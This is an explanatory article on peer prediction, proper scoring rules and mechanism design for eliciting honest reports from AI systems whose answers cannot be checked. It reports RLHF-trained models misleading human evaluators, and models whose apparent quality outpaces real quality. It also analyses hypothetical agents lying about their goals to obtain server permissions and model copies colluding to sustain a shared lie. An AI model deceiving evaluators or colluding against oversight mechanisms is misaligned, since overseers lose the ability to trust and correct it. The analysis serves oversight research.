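# Peer prediction and proposer-solver mechanisms for eliciting hard-to-verify knowledge from AI systems

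## The problem of rewarding answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a method for rewarding honest answers to questions that have no answer key. It scores an agent, human or machine, by how well its report predicts other agents' reports. Economists developed the theory in the mid-2000s for uses such as surveys and long-range forecasts, and AI researchers have since applied it to language models. Proposer-solver mechanisms are a newer approach to a similar problem. A proposer system writes questions, solver systems answer them, and the rewards depend on the pattern of the answers. Both approaches are forms of elicitation, which means getting an agent to report what it knows.

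Such methods are needed when the people grading a model can no longer tell whether its answers are correct. Suppose a developer asks its best language model whether a hundred safety experiments, taken together, show that the next model is safe to release. The model returns a long and fluent report. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and citations but not the conclusion, which depends on how closely the experiments resemble real use and how many of them share a hidden assumption. Experts disagree about both. If the report reads well, the reviewers approve it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often, then makes similar reports more common, whether or not the conclusion was true.

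Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" because it has no clear criterion of success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They worry that even if a model does not deceive on purpose, training will remove the errors that reviewers notice and reject, and leave the ones they miss. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes, but a wrong verdict on a model's safety might be discovered only after the model is released.

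### What happens when approval is the reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on tasks whose answers they knew. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against an automatic stand-in for human ratings. They applied it to two small models, now several generations old, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On the passage questions, with a reward built for that task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to run.

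Using another AI as the grader does not help much if it is no stronger than the model being trained. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. When they trained against a weaker grader instead, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. Even with training stopped at the best point, the weaker grader produced only 8% of the achievable improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated proof grading, offers a likely reason. It found that some AI graders reward authoritative formatting and a plausible set-up in mathematical proofs with fatal logical flaws.

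*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar pattern in daily work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard-to-check tasks, the apparent quality of the outputs improved faster than their actual quality. The post attributes this mainly to poor grading of such tasks in training. This account rests on one heavy user's experience and a guess at the cause, but it fits the experiments.

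Written answer keys also fail once models are strong enough. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Across three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations, 148 of 152 apparent model errors turned out to be faults in the question, the reference answer or the grader. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as (√6/18)P. Experts could repair these keys because each problem had a definite answer that they could derive themselves, which they cannot do for the safety report above.

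### Substitutes for an answer key

Economists faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 proposed solutions and sorts the situations that call for them. In some, only the respondent ever observes the fact, as with side effects in a drug trial. In others, the evidence is gone, as with an eyewitness account, or the answer will arrive later, as with next quarter's sales. The event itself can also make the reward worthless. For example, an adviser who collects a fee only if the firm survives has an incentive to report no risk of bankruptcy.

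Another agent's answer can be used in place of an answer key. If two agents have independently examined the same thing, one agent's report carries information about the other's, so a reward can depend on how well the two reports fit together.

Another measure is how much answers vary across a panel, the group of models, people or repeated samples from one model whose answers the mechanism compares. Suppose a proposer (some papers say challenger) writes a geometry problem, and of sixteen solvers eight answer 12 and eight answer 15. Someone who cannot solve the problem can still tell that at least half the panel is wrong. If all sixteen answer 12, the problem may be easy, or the solvers may share a mistake. A mechanism can therefore reward the proposer for questions that divide the panel without knowing which side is right.

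An outcome that becomes known later can also serve as the answer key. The answerer states a probability now and is scored at resolution, when the outcome is known.

These substitutes differ in how easily they scale and how independent their evidence is. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes this as a general trade-off among rewards. A real outcome doesn't depend on the model that predicted it, but it may take months or years to arrive. A panel of models costs little and answers immediately, but models with similar training data make similar errors. The survey recommends keeping some independent checks, such as periodic expert audits, outside the training loop, where they can show when a reward no longer tracks real ability.

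### Signals, mechanisms and equilibria

The field's vocabulary comes from game theory, and one example illustrates most of it. A travel website wants to know whether a hotel is quiet. Ana and Ben have each spent a night there, in different rooms, and the website cannot check what they say.

Ana's signal is what she heard that night, the private evidence she holds before reporting. The mechanism is the rule the website uses to turn reports into payments. Suppose it pays each guest €10 if the two reports match and nothing otherwise. Ana and Ben also have a common prior, meaning that before their stay they assigned the same probabilities to what the two of them would hear. Suppose they both put 60% on both having a quiet night, 20% on both having a noisy one, and 10% on each of the two mixed cases.

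Suppose Ana heard noise and expects Ben to report honestly. Ana hears noise in 30% of cases, and in two thirds of those Ben hears it too. Writing "noisy" therefore earns her €6.67 on average, and writing "quiet" earns €3.33. If Ana had a quiet night, the chance that Ben did too is six in seven, so "quiet" earns her €8.57 on average and "noisy" earns €1.43. Ana therefore does best by reporting honestly when Ben does, and by symmetry the same holds for Ben. Honest reporting by both is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing strategy alone.

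Honesty is not a dominant strategy here, because a dominant strategy is best whatever the others do. If Ben writes "quiet" regardless of what he heard, Ana should write "quiet" too, and the result is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports no longer depend on what agents know. If the website later installs a sound meter and pays Ana according to its reading, Ben's behaviour no longer affects her payment. Lehmann makes the same distinction across the whole literature, stating that payment against a known truth can make honesty dominant, provided respondents care only about their average payment, while payment against peers can at most make it an equilibrium.

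A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an agent's best choice given stated assumptions about the others. If those assumptions fail, honesty may no longer be the best choice. Lehmann describes an image-labelling game that rewards matching labels. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the partner probably cannot tell the species. Honest reporting would likewise stop being an equilibrium for the guests if noise were so rare that a guest who heard it still expected the other to have slept well.

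### Proper scoring rules

With a sound meter in place, the website can ask for probabilities and score them. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules, both written as losses so that lower is better, are

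- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −log p if the event happens, −log(1 − p) if it does not.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q minimizes expected loss by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p = q.

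A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of a quiet night and says so expects a Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the expected loss to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. With the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.61 for the honest forecast and 0.76 for the exaggerated one. The logarithmic loss also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite loss, while the Brier loss never exceeds 1.

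Payment schemes that seem fair often give people a reason to misreport their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure" or for a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. An evaluator who had no idea would expect $5 from guessing at full confidence but only $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose this scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned readers not to treat the stated confidences as real probabilities.

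A proper score rewards honesty about uncertainty but not greater knowledge. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small language model to give an answer together with its confidence, with the Brier or logarithmic score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to almost zero, because a wrong answer with zero confidence earns a perfect score and wrong answers are easy to produce.

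*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a fix, a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier loss. If the model has probability p of being right and reports it, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model is rewarded for being right as well as for being honest. On a question-answering set, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with this reward, against 0.37 with training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with correctness alone. The weight on the Brier term matters, though. Tan and colleagues doubled it, which makes the average reward negative whenever p is below one half. On the hardest questions in a variant of the same set, accuracy dropped to 9.6%, against 21.0% for training on correctness alone. Both teams used answer keys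 to determine which answers were correct.

### Mutual information

Without an answer key, a score is based on the statistical relationship between reports. A table of the guests' common prior shows how to measure that relationship.

| | Ben: quiet | Ben: noisy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: quiet** | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| **Ana: noisy** | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Total** | 70% | 30% | 100% |

If the two reports were independent, both guests would write "noisy" in 30% × 30% = 9% of cases, but they do so in 20%. The pointwise mutual information of a pair of reports is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual frequency and the frequency expected under independence, log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]. In bits (base 2), it is 1.15 for two noisy reports, 0.29 for two quiet ones and −1.07 for a mixed pair. The value for agreement on the rarer answer is about four times the value for agreement on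 the common one.

Mutual information is the average of these values, weighted by how often each pair occurs: 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 1.15 − 0.2 × 1.07, or about 0.19 bits. It measures how much one report reduces uncertainty about the other. Here, seeing Ana's report reduces the uncertainty about Ben's from 0.88 bits to 0.69 bits. If Ana writes "quiet" every time, the mutual information is zero.

The logarithmic score leads to the same quantity. An observer could predict Ben's report twice, before and after reading Ana's. If Ana wrote "noisy", the observer's probability that Ben will do the same rises from 30% to 67%. If Ben does write "noisy", the observer's logarithmic score improves by log (0.67/0.30), which is again 1.15 bits. Paying Ana this improvement is therefore the same as paying her the pointwise mutual information of the two reports.

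### Scores as incentives and scores as measurements

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this scoring method to language models. Two models answer the same question, and a third, which may be much weaker, estimates the probability of the second answer with and without seeing the first. The first model's score is the increase in log-probability that comes from seeing its answer. They prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if all the models share a common prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average score.

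They use the score both to train models and to rank existing ones, and the theorem applies differently to each use. By their own account, a model has a reason to be honest under the mechanism if training uses the score as its reward, or if the model reasons, while answering, about how to raise its score. The score gives a model that meets neither condition no incentive to be honest. It may still correlate with honesty, perhaps because honest answers to a question resemble one another more than invented ones do, but only tests on questions with known answers can establish whether it does.

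The same issue arises with human respondents. Lehmann finds only sparse, weak evidence that these mechanisms make people more truthful, and blames the mechanisms' complexity, since people cannot respond to an incentive if they don't understand how their reports determine their payment. A model in training doesn't need to understand the incentive, because training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. But in Qiu and colleagues' result, honesty is a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve on, so a model that starts far from honesty may settle in some other equilibrium.

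Proper scoring rules are also used to measure forecasters' accuracy, but propriety guarantees less about these measurements than it does about incentives. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave each of them 65%, while another gave nine of them 99% and the last 1%. The Brier score favours the second forecaster, 0.10 to 0.12 (lower is better), but the logarithmic score favours the first, 0.43 to 0.47, because it penalises the one confident miss so heavily. Choosing a rule therefore involves deciding how heavily to penalise confident mistakes.

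## Peer prediction on a single question

Paying the two hotel guests for matching reports works only if noise is fairly common, and in many other settings the experience to be reported is rare. A buyer who has one bad transaction with a highly rated online seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if she is paid only for agreement, she has a reason to hide her complaint. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) solved this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, published in *Management Science* in 2005. Their mechanism turns each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report and pays the rater according to the forecast's score. They called it the peer-prediction method, a name now used for the whole family of mechanisms.

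### From a report to a forecast

The operator of the mechanism needs the prior probability of each quality the product might have and the probability of each experience given each quality. The raters must believe the same probabilities. The mechanism has four steps.

1. Each rater tries the product and reports a signal, such as "good" or "bad", without seeing the other reports.
2. The operator picks another rater as her peer.
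3. Taking her report as true, the operator uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely the peer is to make each possible report.
4. The operator scores this forecast against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule, and pays her accordingly.

The rater never has to state a probability. She only has to trust the operator to do the calculation correctly.

Suppose a product is good or bad with equal chance, and a rater has a good experience with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.5 if it is bad. After a bad experience, the chance that the product is good falls from 50% to 29%, so the chance that a peer had a good experience is 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.59. After a good experience, it is 0.68. If the operator pays €1 for agreement and the peer reports truthfully, a rater with a bad experience expects €0.59 from writing "good" and €0.41 from telling the truth. Every rater therefore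 writes "good" whatever her experience, and the reports give the operator no information about the product.

With the logarithmic score, the payments are the logarithms of the forecast probabilities:

| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater reports "good"** | ln 0.685 = −0.379 | ln 0.315 = −1.154 |
| **Rater reports "bad"** | ln 0.586 = −0.535 | ln 0.414 = −0.881 |

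A rater with a bad experience who expects her peer to be honest earns 0.586 × (−0.535) + 0.414 × (−0.881) = −0.678 on average by reporting "bad". Reporting "good" earns her 0.586 × (−0.379) + 0.414 × (−1.154) = −0.700. Honesty earns more because a "bad" report is scored as a 59% forecast that the peer will say "good", which matches her belief, while a "good" report is scored as a 68% forecast, which is too high. A rater with a good experience also does better by being honest, earning −0.623 rather than −0.644.

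Miller and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of signals, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium if different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer's signal. In a strict equilibrium, a rater who alone departs from honest reporting lowers their expected score. They call the condition on beliefs stochastic relevance, and show that it fails only for coincidental values of the probabilities.

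### Paying for effort

In the example, honest reporting earns an expected score only about 0.02 higher than lying, and the gain from trying the product is even smaller. A rater who skips the trial and writes "good" expects a score of −0.650, while one who tries the product and reports honestly expects −0.643. Miller and colleagues point out that the operator can multiply all scores by a constant, which leaves the best report unchanged, until the gain from trying the product exceeds the cost of the effort. If the rater values the time spent trying the product at €1, the multiplier must be at least 132.

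At that scale, a rater's payment varies by up to €102 depending on what the peer says. Adding a constant of €153 keeps every payment positive, but the operator then pays about €68 per rating on average to buy €1 of effort. When there are at least three raters, the paper proposes that the operator recover the money by charging each rater's payment to another rater whose report cannot affect it. The gains and losses remain large, though, and a cautious rater might prefer a report whose payment is lower on average but varies less. For such raters, the paper suggests paying in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, or averaging the score over several peers.

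The method also assumes that a rater's signal is all she privately knows about her peer's report. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who has a good idea of what the panel's computer scientists will think of a proposal. The operator's forecast leaves out that knowledge, so the economist may do better by misreporting her own opinion if this moves the forecast closer to what she expects. Miller and colleagues recommend asking for each kind of judgement separately, such as the proposal's quality as seen by each discipline, until the rater has no unreported information that would help to predict a peer's report.

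### When every rater gives the same answer

If every rater says "good" regardless of their experience, each scores −0.379, compared with an average of −0.643 under honest reporting. Always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, because a rater who alone says "bad" scores −0.535. Everyone saying "bad" is a third equilibrium, but each rater then scores −0.881, which is lower than the honest average.

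Miller and colleagues reply that raters cannot all gain by colluding when they fund one another's payments. In the example, every rater then nets exactly zero when all say "good" and zero on average when all report honestly. But raters who always say "good" don't have to try the product, so they still come out ahead by the effort they save. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing peers at random after the reports are in, and bringing in an outside expert when the reports show a suspicious pattern. Choosing peers at random makes it harder for two raters to collude, but a convention of always saying "good" works with any peer.

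Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, proved that every mechanism of this kind with a finite list of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium, whatever its scoring formula. If the players had no signals, the game with the same payment rule would still have an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, possibly one in which players choose at random. Players who do have signals can ignore them and play the same way, and none of them can gain by deviating alone, because the payments depend only on the reports. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, add that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest expected payment, and look for ways to make it the one that stands out to players.

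A small amount of checking may work better than a more elaborate payment rule. In peer grading, for instance, a teaching assistant can mark a few of the assignments that students grade. Gao et al., in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared many peer-prediction mechanisms supplemented by such checks with a simpler scheme, which sometimes checks a report and pays for agreement with the trusted grader, and otherwise pays a fixed amount. The simpler scheme gave stronger guarantees with less access to the trusted grader. Lehmann explains that even rare checks can be enough because multiplying a proper score by the probability of a check does not change which report is best. This assumes that respondents care only about their average payment and that someone can check the question.

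### What pay for agreement elicits

Paying for agreement is nonetheless popular and often useful. The ESP Game, the image-labelling game from the earlier lynx example, collected labels for over one hundred million images. To explain this success, Waggoner and Chen proved that when any set of beliefs implies one correct answer to a question, paying for agreement can make it a strict equilibrium for both players to give the best answer according to their common knowledge. Common knowledge is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. For the lynx photograph, the best such answer is probably "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx".

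This equilibrium does not use anything that only one player knows, and players who start from honest answers may not even reach it. In an example from the paper, two players must name the more likely of two answers, A and B, and earn a point if they agree. There are three possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | Correct answer | Player 1 can tell | Player 2 can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
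| 1 | 40% | A | it is situation 1 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is situation 3 |

Player 1 always knows the correct answer. Player 2 honestly says A in situations 1 and 2, because A is slightly more likely (53%) across those two, and B in situation 3. When Player 1 knows that the answer is B, there is a 58% chance that the situation is 2 and Player 2 will say A, so Player 1 also says A. Since Player 1 now always says A, Player 2 does too, even though Player 1 always knows the correct answer and B is the better guess for someone with no information.

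The designer of a peer-prediction mechanism avoids this result by knowing how the players' signals relate. Waggoner and Chen proved that the designer needs some such knowledge or some restriction on what players might know. Suppose one player, an expert, can distinguish situations that the others cannot. The others then report the same way in all of those situations. If the payment rule takes no account of who knows what, the expert's best report is also the same in all of them, so honesty cannot be the only best choice, although a flat payment would make it as good as any other.

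### Signals that no payment can separate

Knowing how the signals relate is not always enough to make honest reporting strictly best. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, proved that no mechanism can do this when two of an agent's signals lead to the same beliefs about everyone else's signals. Suppose an engineer can tell whether a pump failed from corrosion or fatigue, while the other inspectors see only that it failed. She expects the same reports from them in both cases, so whichever report pays best after corrosion also pays best after fatigue.

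When every signal does lead to different beliefs, a generalised form of peer prediction works by forecasting the reports of all the other agents jointly instead of one peer's report. This helps when a signal is informative only about a combination. Suppose two colleagues each toss a coin in private and a third person learns only whether the coins match. Knowing this doesn't change the odds for either coin, but it rules out two of the four possible pairs, so scoring a forecast of the pair can reward the third person for reporting it. Zhang and Chen also give a version for three or more agents in which the operator needs no prior. Each agent reports a signal, sees one other agent's report, and then predicts the reports of the rest. The Bayesian truth serum, covered in a later section, is also based on asking agents for predictions.

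Peer prediction can thus still work when experts disagree, since noisy signals can be informative about one another. It is harder when one agent knows something that isn't reflected at all in what the others know. A model that has found a subtle flaw in a safety argument, and expects every other reviewer to miss it, is in much the same position as the engineer.

### An experiment with trick-or-treaters

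The theorems establish that honesty is one of several equilibria, but only experiments can show which one people choose. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this online with 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They used Jurca and Faltings's later mechanism, which includes the original as a special case.

The instructions described a group of children visiting a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown asks what it was and pays according to the children's claims. After passing a quiz on the rules, players played 20 or 30 rounds in groups of three or four. They could not communicate, but they could see a summary of the others' past claims. Each player received $1.00 plus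 a bonus equal to the average reward per round, between $0.10 and $1.50.

The researchers varied the payment rule to make uninformative play less and less attractive. In a fifth version, players worked alone for a fixed $0.90 per round.

| Payment rule | Honest play pays | Identical claims pay | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's favoured | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% of games at all M&M's; 5% or fewer honest |
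| Three players, both sweets equal | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% of games at all gummy bears; under 4% honest |
| Four players, identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | no game honest; under 5% at a three-against-one equilibrium |
| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | no game honest; under 2% at all M&M's |
| One player, fixed pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | two thirds of players honest throughout |

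With the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's from beginning to end and another third switched to it during the game. With the second, the two conventions paid the same and players chose gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55%). In the exit survey, players said they had done this on purpose. The last two group rules stopped most players from settling on one answer but did not make them honest. With the third rule, more than half used a strategy close to claiming at random. With the fourth, no game was honest, and the average payment was $0.57, above the $0.50 from honest play.

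Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm where honest reporting takes no more effort than strategic play. They are careful about how far the result extends. Their players saw the sweet on the screen, so reporting it took no effort, whereas a real reviewer must read the paper before forming an opinion and may need to be paid to do so. Players also faced the same partners in every round, which made it easier to settle on a convention. The fixed-pay group, unlike the others, had no partners to watch, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of seeing other people's claims. The experiment does show that people can reach an uninformative equilibrium within twenty rounds without speaking to one another.

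### Agents whose goals are unknown

In all the work above, agents care only about the payment. An AI agent may also care about what happens as a result of its report, and its developer may not know what it wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) extends peer prediction to such agents. It defines an agent's type as the actions the agent can take, what it wants, and what it believes about the world and the other agents. Each agent reports a type, and the mechanism then gives each agent instructions. The paper's third example, peer discipline, shows that under certain conditions the designer can get any outcome that the agents are able to carry out.

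The reward for an agent that follows its instruction is

Λ × [2b(r) − Σ b(k)²] − u(a)

b is the set of probabilities that an agent of the reported type would assign to the other agents' types, b(r) is the probability it gives to the types they reported, and the sum runs over every combination k that they could have reported. The bracket is the Brier score, rewritten so that higher values are better. u(a) is the benefit that an agent of the reported type would get from the instructed actions a, and Λ is a scale that the designer chooses. An agent that disobeys gets a reward of minus infinity.

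The infinite penalty makes agents obey. Subtracting u(a) cancels the agent's own stake in the outcome, if it has reported its goals honestly. Under the score, an agent that pretends to be another type loses, on average, Λ times the squared distance between the two types' beliefs about the other agents. Let δ be the smallest such squared distance, and M the most any agent could gain from the outcome by lying. Honesty is an equilibrium whenever Λ is at least M/δ. If no two types have the same beliefs, δ is positive, so a large enough Λ exists. Bergemann and colleagues argue that a large Λ is realistic for AI agents because rewards in training, unlike payments to people, are free.

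The worked example has two agents and a state of the world that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. In state 1 both agents are of type H. In state 0 one of them, chosen at random, is of type L. The human wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1. An H agent believes that the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain that the other is H. An H agent expects a score of 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L. An L agent expects 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. Lying lowers either type's expected score by 2/9, and when both agents are honest the human gets the right actions every time.

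### Testing the assumptions

Zhang and Chen's condition on beliefs, which they found for signals, also applies to goals here. Consider two types of coding agent with identical abilities and identical beliefs about other agents. One wants only to finish its task, and the other also wants lasting access to the company's servers. The developer would like to give broad permissions only to the first type. Any given report has the same expected score for both types, so no value of Λ discourages the second type from claiming to be the first to gain the permissions. The mechanism can identify bad intentions only to the extent that they come with different beliefs about other agents.

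Small differences in belief are enough in theory, but they require a large Λ, which magnifies any error in the beliefs the designer records. Suppose one type thinks that a peer is cooperative with probability 60% and another type thinks 61%. With only two possibilities for the peer, δ is 0.0002, so if M is 1, Λ must be at least 5,000. Now suppose the designer records the first type's belief as 62% by mistake. The 61% recorded for the second type is then closer to what the first type actually believes, and an honest agent of the first type loses about 3 points in expected score compared with lying, three times the largest possible gain from the outcome.

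Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark and say they also want mechanisms that depend less on exactly what agents believe about one another. They note that their method, unlike that of Qiu and colleagues, requires the designer to know each type's beliefs but does not need a common prior.

Unlimited rewards raise a different problem. The formula adds reward and the agent's own goals in the same units, so it applies only to an agent that will give up any goal for enough reward. It does not apply to a trained model that no longer receives rewards, or whose training left it with goals that no reward outweighs. A developer can block some actions, which has the same effect as the infinite penalty, but blocking them does not make the agent's report honest.

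The theorem also shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues leave excluding other equilibria to future work. Their worked example has another equilibrium, in which the first agent always reports H and the second always reports L. If the partner always reports H, reporting L earns 1 and reporting H earns 7/9. If the partner always reports L, reporting H earns 1/9 and reporting L earns −1, so neither agent gains by changing alone. Both agents always receive the instruction to take action 0, which is right only half the time.

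Copies of one model fit the theory badly, although they are a natural choice for a panel because they are cheap and equally capable. Suppose a model is either well-intentioned or not, and each copy knows that the other has the same intentions. The two types then have maximally different beliefs, so the theorem's condition holds easily. Two honest copies each score 1. Two ill-intentioned copies that both claim to be well-intentioned also score 1, because each claim predicts the other perfectly, and they keep whatever they gain from the deception. A copy that confesses alone scores −1. Raising Λ, the scale meant to enforce honesty, increases the penalty for confessing and so makes the shared lie more stable.

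Copies of a model may collude even when collusion is not an equilibrium. In the worked example, an honest agent earns an average score of 2/3, while two agents that always report H earn 7/9 each. Always reporting H is not an equilibrium, since either agent could switch to L and earn 1. But two copies with the same weights and instructions tend to adopt the same strategy, so neither switches alone. A later section describes experiments that test whether current language models collude in this way.

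Another example in the same paper uses no reports and bases the agents' rewards on the gap between their actions. Two agents know the right number, such as a fair estimate of a project's cost, but each has a bias. The human cannot see the biases and knows only how they relate, for instance that they are equal and opposite. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards under which the gap between the two answers reveals the biases, and the rewards then offset them. If one agent wants to answer 1 too high and the other 1 too low, a suitable setting of the rewards brings both answers within 0.1 of the truth, and a stricter one brings them closer. If the agents are two copies with the same bias, the gap is zero, so the rewards correct nothing and both answers are off by the full bias.

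## Peer prediction across many questions

An operator needs several similar questions to tell whether two raters agree because both tried the product or because both always write "good". Raters who report their experience give matching reports more often when they review the same product than when they review different ones, while raters who always write "good" match equally often in both cases. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this comparison in a mechanism for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image is offensive.

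### Paying for agreement above chance

Suppose Ana and Ben stay at the same twenty hotels. At each hotel, as in their common prior, there is a 60% chance that both have a quiet night, a 20% chance that both have a noisy one, and a 10% chance of each mixed case. The operator scores each hotel in two steps.

1. Add one point if Ana's report on this hotel matches Ben's.
2. Subtract one point if Ana's report on a second hotel matches Ben's report on a third.

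Both guests receive the result. Neither knows in advance which hotels the operator will compare, and each sees the hotels in a different random order.

Honest guests match on the same hotel 80% of the time. On different hotels they both write "quiet" 49% of the time and both write "noisy" 9% of the time, so they match 58% of the time, and their average score is 0.22. If both always write "quiet", they gain one point and lose one point every time, so they score zero. If only Ana does so, she matches Ben 70% of the time on both the same hotel and different ones, so her average score is also zero. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, as Waggoner and Chen proved it must, but it no longer earns a positive score.

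Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. The operator does not need to know the probabilities. The proof requires that agents who make an effort are right at least half the time and that the answers are not certain beforehand.

Paying for effort also becomes cheaper. The product raters in the earlier example match 59% of the time on the same product and 54.5% of the time on different products. If every product serves in each role, trying a product earns a rater 0.045 more points on average, so a multiplier of about 22 covers €1 of effort, compared with 132 before.

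### When some wrong answers are close

With more than two possible answers, paying only for exact matches can reward vagueness. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analysed this with a table of differences. For each pair of answers, they take the probability that two agents give that pair on the same question and subtract the probability that they would give it on different questions. Here is such a table for two people who grade essays and often confuse "poor" with "fair":

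| | Grader 2: poor | Grader 2: fair | Grader 2: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: poor** | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| **Grader 1: fair** | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| **Grader 1: good** | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.16 |

If two graders earn a point only when their grades match exactly, honest grading earns them 0.26 points on average, the sum of the diagonal. If both write "poor" whenever they think an essay is poor or fair, they also match when one thinks it is poor and the other thinks it is fair. This adds the two entries of 0.03 and raises their average to 0.32, but the operator can no longer tell from the grades which essays they thought were poor and which they thought were fair.

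Shnayder and colleagues' solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two answers as agreeing whenever their entry in the table is positive. "Poor" and "fair" now count as agreement, so honest graders score 0.32 on average. No strategy can do better, because honest graders' scores include every positive entry and no negative one. A grader who always gives the same grade averages zero, because each row and column sums to zero.

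Graders who merge "poor" and "fair" earn 0.32, the same as honest graders, because the two grades have the same pattern of plus and minus signs. Shnayder and colleagues therefore claim only "informed truthfulness", meaning that no strategies pay more than honesty and uninformative ones pay strictly less. On a five-point scale where each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, every grade has a different pattern, so merging grades lowers a grader's pay.

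They checked how common these patterns are in 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. Paying for exact matches was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or more. On roughly half of the 104 questions, no two grades shared a pattern, so correlated agreement also discouraged merging grades.

The operator needs the signs in the table to score answers. If they are unknown, the operator can estimate them from one half of the questions and use them to score the other half, so that no answer affects the rule that scores it. Estimates from a limited number of questions contain errors, however, so agents may gain a little by misreporting. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many questions.

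### Kong's determinant mechanism

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a payment rule that doesn't require an estimate of how the agents' answers relate.

1. Every agent answers the same questions, at least 2C of them, without communicating.
2. The operator splits the questions into two parts with at least C in each.
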